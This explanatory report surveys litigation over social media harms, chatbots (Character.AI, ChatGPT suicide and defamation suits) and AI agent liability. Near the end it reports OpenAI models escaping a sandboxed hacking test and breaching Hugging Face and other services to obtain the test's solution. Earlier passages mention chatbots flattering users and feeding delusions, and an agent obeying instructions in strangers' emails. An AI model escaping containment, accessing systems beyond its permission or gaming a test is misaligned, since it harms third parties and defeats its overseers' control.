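The second Los Angeles bellwether trial, planned for July, did not take place because TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled with the plaintiff, a teenager from Florida, who then dropped the case against Meta. In September TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million. The next Los Angeles trial concerned two girls, a 16-year-old from Illinois and an 18-year-old from Mississippi, who blamed the apps for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube settled with both girls weeks before the trial. Meta settled with one days before it and with the other on October 30, two days after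 jury selection began. Snap, the last defendant, settled on November 2 (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). The jury never heard opening statements, and the terms are confidential.

By early November, K.G.M.'s was still the only verdict in an individual's case. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), Eric Goldman, the law professor who doubted the Snapchat parents' case, says this is a problem because nobody learns from a settled test case how a jury would have decided it. One verdict is a poor guide to the value of thousands of claims, particularly while Meta is appealing it.

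The companies might well win some of these trials. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks they have a decent defense on causation, because it's hard for a plaintiff to show that a particular feature harmed her. The two girls said they had started on YouTube as early as age 3 and on the other apps at around 9. A jury would have had to separate the effects of four apps from one another and from everything else in a child's life, and to consider whether unhappiness had caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it. The states avoided most of this difficulty by suing over what Meta told the public and what data it collected, so they didn't have to prove that Instagram had made any particular child ill.

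Dickinson believes the companies are settling even cases they might win, because the companies are unpopular and one jury could award an enormous sum. Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a child safety group, suspects that Snap was more afraid of its own documents, thousands of which she says a trial would have made public. Either explanation fits the timing. If Gardner is right, the settlements deprive parents and regulators of evidence about a product that children still use. The terms are confidential, so the public also can't tell whether they require changes to the apps, as A.M.'s settlement with Omegle did.

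### Are teenagers better off?

Nobody has measured any effect of the verdicts or settlements on teenagers' mental health. In early December 2026, Meta's first deadline for changing the apps was still several weeks away, and the deadline for the two-hour limit was almost three months away. The auditor won't publish a first summary until after August 2027.

Even then, the results may show more about Meta's compliance than about how teenagers are doing. For example, Meta must give the auditor figures on how well the interruptions work for heavy users, but less time on Instagram doesn't necessarily mean better sleep or less depression. Béjar wants obligations tied to the harm young people experience, with that harm measured by someone other than Meta. Meta announced that it would set up an independent research foundation and share consenting users' data with it, but PPC Land found no mention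 of the foundation in the agreement. The states therefore probably can't use the judgment to make Meta follow through.

Meta doesn't have to apply the limits in Florida. If it leaves them out there, researchers could find out more by comparing Florida's teenagers with those in neighboring Georgia and Alabama before and after February 2027. They would also need to track time on other apps, because a teenager who leaves Instagram after two hours may go to bed or may switch to YouTube. Some may turn to an AI chatbot, which the judgment expressly excludes when it defines which new competitors must accept the same limits.

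## Can a company be sued for what its chatbot says?

Yes, and American judges have let several such claims go ahead, but no jury appears to have reached a verdict in one yet. The Snapchat and Instagram plaintiffs got past Section 230 by separating an app's design from what people posted on it. Separating the two is harder with a chatbot because the company's own model writes the replies, which plaintiffs often blame for the harm.

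Chatbot companies have argued that their software isn't a product and that the Constitution protects its output as speech. They have said much less about Section 230, for tactical reasons. A Florida mother's suit over the death of her 14-year-old son was the first serious test of the product and speech arguments.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after he turned 14. The app lets people talk to AI characters, and his favorites came from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, says that his mental health declined badly as he came to depend on these conversations, some of which were romantic, and that he told the characters about suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in February 2024.

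In October 2024, Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both founders had worked before starting the company. She alleged that the defendants had designed characters to pass for real people and released them to children without adequate safeguards. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence and deceptive practices.

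The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, but on May 21, 2025, she let most of it proceed, including the claims against Google and both founders. She threw out the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, Futurism reported. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group whose lawyers represented Garcia, says Google stayed in the case because Garcia had plausibly alleged that it gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers. The ruling should worry AI labs because Google didn't run the app.

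### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability covers products, and Character Technologies argued that it had supplied software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Conway only partly rejected the argument. She treated the app as a product where the claims concern its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

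The distinction comes from cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. A chatbot can resemble the encyclopedia or the charts, depending on what somebody asks it.

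Some of Garcia's complaints fit Conway's distinction easily. An app maker can check users' ages, or let them block sexual content, without deciding which sentences a character may produce. The complaint that a model agrees with its users too readily is much harder to classify. A company shapes that tendency in training, which makes it look like design, but users encounter it only as words. Lawyers in later suits against OpenAI make both kinds of complaint. They object to ChatGPT's long-term memory, which OpenAI could switch off much as Snap switched off its speed filter, and to its flattery, which OpenAI can't switch off that way.

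Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, describes courts asking whether a particular feature works like something product law already covers, such as a warning or a safety mechanism. Judges may therefore not need to decide whether product law covers software in general. This approach helps plaintiffs reach discovery, so a company might have to hand over its test results even if it wins the legal argument years later.

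OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its court filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If judges agree that it is a service, families could no longer sue under strict liability but could still sue for negligence. The two claims are so similar in design cases that families might lose less than the effort spent on the dispute suggests. In California, though, they would lose the rule that requires the company to justify its design.

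### Is its output protected speech?

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment bars lawsuits over harmful speech, according to slides on the case from George Mason University (2026). Courts have repeatedly rejected lawsuits that blamed songs, films and games for suicides or violence. In the 1980s, for example, parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide lost in California. Because users have a right to receive speech, the company could make this argument without claiming that a machine has rights of its own.

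Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but she said the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots). Payne (2025), in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, noted that she had rejected the free-speech defense "at least for now". Conway said only that she wasn't prepared to call the output speech at that stage, so Tech Justice Law goes too far in describing the ruling as if it had settled that chatbot output isn't protected.

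*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. FIRE has a point, because if a state banned chatbots from criticizing the police, most people would consider it censorship even though no human had written the criticism.

Calling the output speech wouldn't end every lawsuit. People can already sue over some kinds of speech, including fraud and defamation (false statements that damage a reputation). In 1997 a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. And requiring an age check doesn't limit what a chatbot may discuss, although it may keep some people from using it. The speech defense is therefore stronger against a claim that a chatbot gave someone a dangerous idea than against a claim that the company left out a safeguard.

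### Who wrote the words?

Section 230 covers only other people's content. Conway's ruling didn't address Section 230, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. As of October 2025, no court had decided whether it covers text that an AI model generates (Fortune, 2025). By May 2026, the parties to the main ChatGPT cases in California still hadn't argued the point, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

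A company's best defense is that its model only recombines what other people wrote. According to an article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, this defense should fail when a chatbot makes a false statement that appeared nowhere in its training data. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner also thinks the defense is hard to sustain when a model writes new text in response to a user's prompt.

The closest rulings support that view but don't settle it. According to Crowell & Moring, another law firm, a federal court decided in 2024 that the social network X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, the same court found that AI tools that improve or rewrite advertisements might not be protected. These results are consistent because rewriting adds the company's own words to someone else's, which moderation doesn't do. A chatbot that writes a whole reply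 adds even more. It is harder to say whether the law protects an AI summary that accurately repeats a lie from a newspaper's website.

Companies have a good reason not to press a Section 230 defense. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests they fear a ruling that AI output isn't speech at all, which would take away their First Amendment defense as well. The two defenses also conflict, because a company claiming its own free-speech rights wants the output to count as its expression, while Section 230 covers only content that comes from someone else. TikTok ran into this problem in 2024, when a federal appeals court treated its recommendations as its own expression and denied it Section 230 protection for them.

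None of these questions reached an appeals court in Garcia's case. In January 2026 the defendants told the court that they had agreed to settle with her, and they also settled with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They didn't disclose the terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, and Conway's ruling doesn't bind other judges. Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), had warned that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope or lead to enough lawsuits to destroy the AI industry.

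### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in California in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, their lawyers say OpenAI already had a safer design that could block users who asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

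OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. It told the court in November 2025 that he had shown signs of risk for several years before using the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A jury might take those messages as evidence that OpenAI did what it reasonably could, or that its system repeatedly detected the danger but continued the conversation.

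Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases* (2025) describes seven more suits that the group and another firm filed on November 6, 2025, for people who had suffered delusions and for the families of people who had died by suicide. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined 12 cases, including the Raines', in a state version of multidistrict litigation. The order in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. His family had filed first and probably had the most to lose from waiting. The order paused all 12 cases, including arguments over whether the claims were legally valid, until a trial judge took charge. No trial date appears to be public.

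Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on October 16 and expected them to join the group. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers say he had no history of mental illness. If that's right, it would be harder for OpenAI to use the causation defense it raised against the Raines.

Court papers, news reports and law firms' announcements identify at least 28 private suits against OpenAI over harm linked to ChatGPT by the end of October 2026. The real number is probably higher. Several concern people whom a user attacked:

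- **The killing of Suzanne Adams.** Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. One suit, in state court, blames ChatGPT for her death, and another, in federal court, blames it for his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the second suit while the first went ahead, according to the Daily Journal, so two courts may reach different conclusions about the same conversations.
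- **The Tumbler Ridge school shooting in British Columbia.** Edelson (2026), the law firm behind seven suits, says OpenAI knew of the danger eight months in advance and chose not to tell the police.
- **The 2025 shooting at Florida State University.** OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports its argument that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

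What OpenAI knew could decide these cases. Since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California therapists have had to take reasonable steps to protect anyone to whom a patient poses a serious danger. The duty depends on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and nobody yet knows whether a chatbot company has a similar relationship with its users. If courts say it does, OpenAI would have to report more people to the police, including some who pose no danger, such as novelists and angry teenagers.

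The fastest result came in a stalking case. In April 2026 a woman said that ChatGPT had fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that within about a week of her suing, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended. OpenAI had already suspended it, so the order only prevented the company from restoring it and did nothing to stop other users from using ChatGPT to stalk someone.

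### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, seeking changes that would affect every user. The suit also seeks to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). The case spent part of the summer in federal court. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported that it had returned to Florida state court by mid-September.

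On September 28, Uthmeier asked a judge in Highlands County, Florida, for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing new models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. He argues that OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). As of early December, the judge appears not to have ruled.

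He has a better chance of getting an order that keeps minors off ChatGPT than one that stops the development of new models. He alleges that ChatGPT spurs young people to violence, so keeping them off it would address that harm directly, and Florida can regulate what companies sell to children in the state. A county judge would need much stronger evidence to halt development in California of a model that nobody has used yet. Such an order would also let one state decide which models people everywhere else can use.

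Kentucky sued the chatbot company Character Technologies early in 2026, before Florida brought its own case, and accused it of unfair and deceptive practices, according to two psychiatrists discussing the cases (Frances and Pierre, 2026). As in the states' case against Meta, an attorney general who sues over deception may not have to prove that a chatbot caused any particular death.

### Did lawsuits make chatbots safer?

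Both companies changed their products soon after families sued, but regulators and journalists were pressing them in the same weeks.

| Change | Date | Lawsuits | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI announces suicide-prevention messages and stricter settings for minors | October 2024 | Garcia sues the same week | National press reports her son's death the same week |
| OpenAI describes planned safeguards | August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue the same day | 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies the day before |
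| OpenAI launches parental controls | September 29, 2025 | The Raines' suit is a month old | Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a Senate hearing earlier in September |
| Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | October 29, 2025 | Garcia's claims had survived in May; three more suits followed in September | The same federal inquiry, a new California chatbot law and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |

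The lawsuits probably explain the timing of the announcements made on the day or in the week that families sued, but are less likely to explain all the work behind those announcements. For instance, OpenAI introduced break reminders for long sessions three weeks before the Raines sued, and said then that it was working on recognizing distress.

The parental controls are more likely to have resulted from a lawsuit. They let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. OpenAI promised them within a week of the Raines' suit and before the federal inquiry opened, but the attorneys general had acted a day before the suit. The controls also do nothing for a teenager whose parents never set them up or who opens a second account.

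Character.AI's ban was the biggest change, but the evidence that a lawsuit caused it is weaker. The ban came a year after Garcia sued. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, not her case, though a company in the middle of a lawsuit has good reason not to credit the plaintiff. The federal inquiry, California's law and the suits might each have been enough to prompt the ban. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes how they all arrived within a few weeks that autumn.

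Press coverage can also push a company to change its chatbots without a lawsuit. In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. A senator then opened an investigation, and about two weeks after the report Meta said it was retraining the chatbots to avoid romantic talk and discussions of self-harm with teenagers.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at the center of many of the suits, from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI said few people still chose the model, and Snap said much the same about its speed filter. Nobody has published good evidence on whether any of these changes reduced suicides or delusions.

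### When a chatbot makes false accusations

Lawsuits over false statements avoid much of the argument about products, because defamation law is about words. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzlement. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), OpenAI argued that the journalist knew the claim was false and that its terms warned users not to rely on ChatGPT's answers. A judge let the suit proceed in January 2024, but OpenAI won in May 2025 without a trial. The judge found that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the answer as fact, that Walters hadn't shown OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no loss.

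By contrast, on May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had linked a publishing house and its subsidiary to scams when people searched for terms including the word "scam". According to the headnotes to LG München I (2026), the summaries are Google's own content, so Google can't use the protections that European law gives to search engines and to companies that host other people's material.

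The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the claims for themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The company says its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. In June, the ruling wasn't final and Google planned to appeal, according to Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026).

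The two cases are compatible because the plaintiffs wanted different things. Walters had to prove fault because he sought damages, while the publishers sought an order to stop the statements, which German law grants without proof of fault. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the German court's theory of liability unusual. A company that hosts other people's posts can generally wait for a complaint before removing one. If the summaries are Google's own words, Google is liable for false ones as soon as they appear, so it has a reason to check them beforehand. But an order to remove a few sentences is easy to obey, so Google would need to face many such orders, or claims for damages, before it redesigned the system.

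Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, may have a stronger claim for money than Walters did. He has sued Google in Ontario over an AI Overview that wrongly described him as a sex offender. A First Nation in Nova Scotia had canceled his concert in December 2025 after seeing the overview, whereas the only person known to have read ChatGPT's false statement about Walters didn't believe it. Canadian law also doesn't normally require a defamed person to prove that the publisher was careless.

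### When a chatbot gives professional advice

Nippon Life, an insurer, sued OpenAI in Chicago in March 2026, accusing it of practicing law without a license through ChatGPT. The insurer says that a woman who had settled her disability claim used ChatGPT to try to reopen it. ChatGPT allegedly encouraged her to doubt her lawyer and then helped her write a stream of baseless court filings, which Nippon had to pay its lawyers to answer.

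This approach could cover the "ideas or expressions" that Conway excluded from Garcia's product claims. Lawyers and doctors give advice in words, and courts make them pay when bad advice hurts a client. But Nippon was the opponent of the woman who got the advice, and lawyers generally owe few duties to a client's opponent. OpenAI can also argue that she chose to file the papers herself.

The idea fits medical cases better, because the person who took the advice is the one who got hurt. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they allege ChatGPT in effect practiced medicine without a license when it planned how she should reduce her medication. A Florida pastor had sued OpenAI in July, alleging that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary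 embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

Plaintiffs who call ChatGPT a professional make it easier for OpenAI to say that it provides a service, not a product. They can plead both theories and let the court choose, but they can't expect a jury to find both equally natural. Under the professional theory, OpenAI could also easily reduce its risk by having ChatGPT refuse medical and legal questions. That would protect some people from dangerous advice, but it would hurt people who can't afford a doctor or a lawyer and would have got a good answer.

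## Who is liable when an AI agent acts and causes harm?

The business that deploys an AI agent is usually the easiest party to hold liable. A victim may also have a claim against the developer of the agent's underlying model or the user who gave the agent instructions, but no court appears to have divided the blame among all three after a trial. The closest rulings concern an airline's chatbot, software that screens job applicants, and a browser assistant that shops on Amazon.

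The harm a chatbot causes falls mostly on people who chose to use it, but an agent can also harm strangers, who never agreed to any terms of service and may struggle to find out whose agent it was.

### Why an AI agent isn't a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for somebody else, the principal, and under the principal's control. A lawyer who negotiates a settlement is her client's agent. If an agent signs a contract within her authority, the principal has to honor it. If an employee carelessly injures someone while doing her job, her employer has to pay, even if it trained and supervised her well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability.

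The Ohio customer who lost $82,000 to a forged invoice would have an easier case if a human bookkeeper had paid it. She could show that the bookkeeper was careless, and his employer would owe her the money even if it had managed him well. An AI agent can't be careless in the legal sense, because only a person or a company can owe anyone a duty. It also can't agree to act for anybody or pay damages. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody expected. So the customer has to show a fault in the product or in something a company did, such as setting no spending limit.

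A judge could treat the software like an employee and make the deployer pay for harm from anything it does that would be careless in a human. This would help victims a great deal, because someone like the Ohio customer could compare the agent with a competent bookkeeper instead of hiring experts to explain how the company should have built it. But it would be a new rule, and it would come close to strict liability for the deployer.

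### What a victim can claim from the deployer

Customers can sue a deployer for breaking its promises, advertising deceptively or failing to take reasonable care. Air Canada lost the best-known case over a chatbot's mistake. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

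In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

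The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. But the reasoning applies more strongly to agents. An airline that is liable for a chatbot's wrong description of a refund would struggle to deny liability for an agent that canceled the wrong passenger's ticket.

People who have no contract with the deployer have a harder case, because they would usually have to show that it was careless in what it allowed the agent to do. The deployer chooses which accounts the agent can reach, how much it can spend and when a human must approve its actions. If the deployer can't predict what another company's model will do, it has a reason to give the agent fewer permissions, so it can't easily use that unpredictability as a defence.

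Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law* says that courts' answers have "consistently run toward the deploying entity", meaning the business that uses the agent. Moffatt's case fits that pattern. But *AI and the Law* acknowledges that there are few cases. In the leading one on hiring software, the plaintiff sued the software's supplier rather than the businesses that used it.

### What a victim can claim from the developer

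A victim usually has no contract with the developer, which leaves negligence and product liability as grounds for a lawsuit. Under the American Law Institute's product rules, the supplier of a component is liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and that work made the product defective.

In the Ohio case, the AI lab would say that it sold a sound general-purpose model and that the budgeting company should have limited transfers. The customer would reply that a model that follows instructions in strangers' emails is defective in any product that reads email. Her argument is good, but the product rules don't cover purely financial losses like hers. If an agent with the same flaw had unlocked a stranger's front door for a burglar, the lab would be more likely to be held liable.

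Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks leading AI labs are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility for harm, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. She would hold the companies that host and deploy models partly responsible when their choices contribute to it. One argument for her view is that the lab can fix a flaw once for thousands of deployers. This argument is weaker for open models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't monitor the copies or force anyone to update them.

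Labs and deployers can agree between themselves who will pay for a lawsuit. For example, a deployer might promise to cover the lab's losses. But such promises "do not bind consumers or regulators", according to an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit quoted in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The Ohio customer could still sue the lab, which would then be repaid only if the budgeting company had the money.

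### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and been rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday replied that it wasn't Mobley's employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, let the case go ahead on the theory that the company itself, not its software, was the employers' agent. According to Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed Workday their "traditional function" of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview.

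Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports that, before ruling, Lin asked the lawyers whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold software that rejected everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The employers could say they never meant to discriminate, and the vendor could say the law didn't cover it. If the vendor is treated as the employers' agent, the law does cover it, and it can be held liable. But Lin's ruling depends on the wording of federal discrimination laws, which expressly cover an employer's agents, so the Ohio customer couldn't simply use it against an AI lab.

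Suing the supplier also reveals patterns across employers. One employer's rejection of Mobley proves almost nothing, and he could hardly have brought 100 separate lawsuits. Workday told the court that its system had processed about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. If even one in 10,000 of those rejections was discriminatory, that would affect 110,000 applications.

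The court is still a long way from deciding whether Workday's software discriminated against any applicants. In 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a group. Applicants aged 40 or over who had used the system since September 24, 2020 had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. On June 22, 2026, Lin let most of the newest claims go ahead, including one that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment history to weed out people with disabilities, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also held that California's discrimination law can protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters.

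Workday denies discriminating and says its tools don't make hiring decisions. If it can prove that employers made those decisions themselves, the theory that they delegated hiring to Workday becomes much weaker.

### What a victim can claim from the user

A user can be liable for negligence if she gives an agent reckless instructions or ignores signs that it is misbehaving. She may also have to honor its purchases. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law under which automated programs can make binding contracts even if no human reviews them. A shopper whose agent orders the wrong sofa is therefore probably bound by the purchase.

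Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first appeals court ruling on AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. Amazon sued under the Act and a similar California law, alleging that the assistant didn't identify itself and had no permission to be on its site. In March 2026 a judge barred the assistant from Amazon accounts, reasoning that it needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's.

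The assistant runs on the customer's computer. It takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon's directly.

Because of this arrangement, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on August 4. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It reasoned that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the tool's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims against Perplexity. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

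The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the assistant's actions, so the ruling doesn't make users liable for everything their agents do. The result might also be different for a more independent agent, or for one whose provider connects directly to the website, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Providers therefore have an incentive to run their agents through customers' computers, which can reduce their exposure to hacking claims but doesn't make the agents safer.

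On September 10 the appeals court left its ruling against Amazon in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon says Perplexity's servers didn't work the way the company had told the judges they did. If Amazon can show that the servers behaved differently from the court's description, it may be able to revive its hacking claims too.

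Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. A pop-up told shoppers that using an unauthorized agent broke the conditions they had agreed to. The agent therefore puts the customer in breach of her own contract. Amazon is more likely to close her account than to sue her, but a bank or an employer with a larger loss might sue.

### Blaming the AI in California

In California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which took effect on January 1, 2026.

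Courts sometimes excuse a careless defendant because someone else's unexpected act came between the carelessness and the injury. Without AB 316, the budgeting company might have sought the same excuse by blaming its agent. It could have admitted that it should have set a spending limit, but claimed that the agent's independent decision to empty the account was the real cause of the loss.

AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable by itself. A plaintiff still needs a valid claim, such as negligence, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was more to blame. The forbidden argument can be very similar to the permitted ones. For example, the budgeting company can't argue that its agent acted on its own, but it could use much of the same evidence to argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do.

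The law may therefore change the outcome of fewer cases than its supporters hope. Air Canada's version of the argument failed without such a statute. The law's clearest benefit is that plaintiffs no longer have to spend money answering the argument.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking skills and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that the models were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, but they reached the internet and went to "extreme lengths" to get the solution to the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before anyone knew whose models were behind it. OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21, and by July 28 it had found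 four other services that its agents had breached.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, made requests of OpenAI instead of suing it. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he asked OpenAI to publish the complete record of what the agents did and to provide $100 million of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build cyber defenses. OpenAI hadn't committed to either by the end of July.

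A court probably wouldn't have given Delangue what he wanted. Damages would have covered Hugging Face's losses, such as the cost of investigating the break-in and repairing its systems, but probably not a fund for the wider community. Discovery could have produced the agents' records, which Delangue wanted researchers everywhere to study, but OpenAI would have asked the judge to keep them confidential.

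If Hugging Face sued, it wouldn't have to divide the blame among a developer, a deployer and a user, because OpenAI was all three. It would still have to show that OpenAI was careless. Some security researchers blamed human error, saying OpenAI hadn't properly isolated the test. The Next Web suggests that in this case the company owes an apology rather than a fund. But in a negligence suit, human error would be the best thing Hugging Face could prove, because setting up a dangerous test badly is careless. OpenAI would have a better defense if it could show that it had isolated the models as well as anyone could and that they had escaped anyway.

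Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence when it should have expected a lawsuit, and after such a letter, OpenAI would struggle to claim it hadn't expected one. OpenAI had many records to preserve. Its staff said in August that they had already examined more than 7 billion logs, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026).

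California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. His public nuisance claim, unlike a hacking claim, doesn't require proof that OpenAI wanted its models to hack anyone.

### Hacking without intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. OpenAI intended to run a test, and its staff have said the models then acted in a way the company "did not intend". Unless a court rejects that account, it's hard to say OpenAI intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers.

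It's just as hard to attribute intent to the models. "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Judge John Hinderaker asked during the Perplexity argument, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. He and his colleagues later ruled that Perplexity's assistant wasn't a person under the hacking law, so its intent couldn't make it liable. The judges could at least point to a customer who had asked the assistant to shop on Amazon, whereas nobody asked OpenAI's models to visit Hugging Face.

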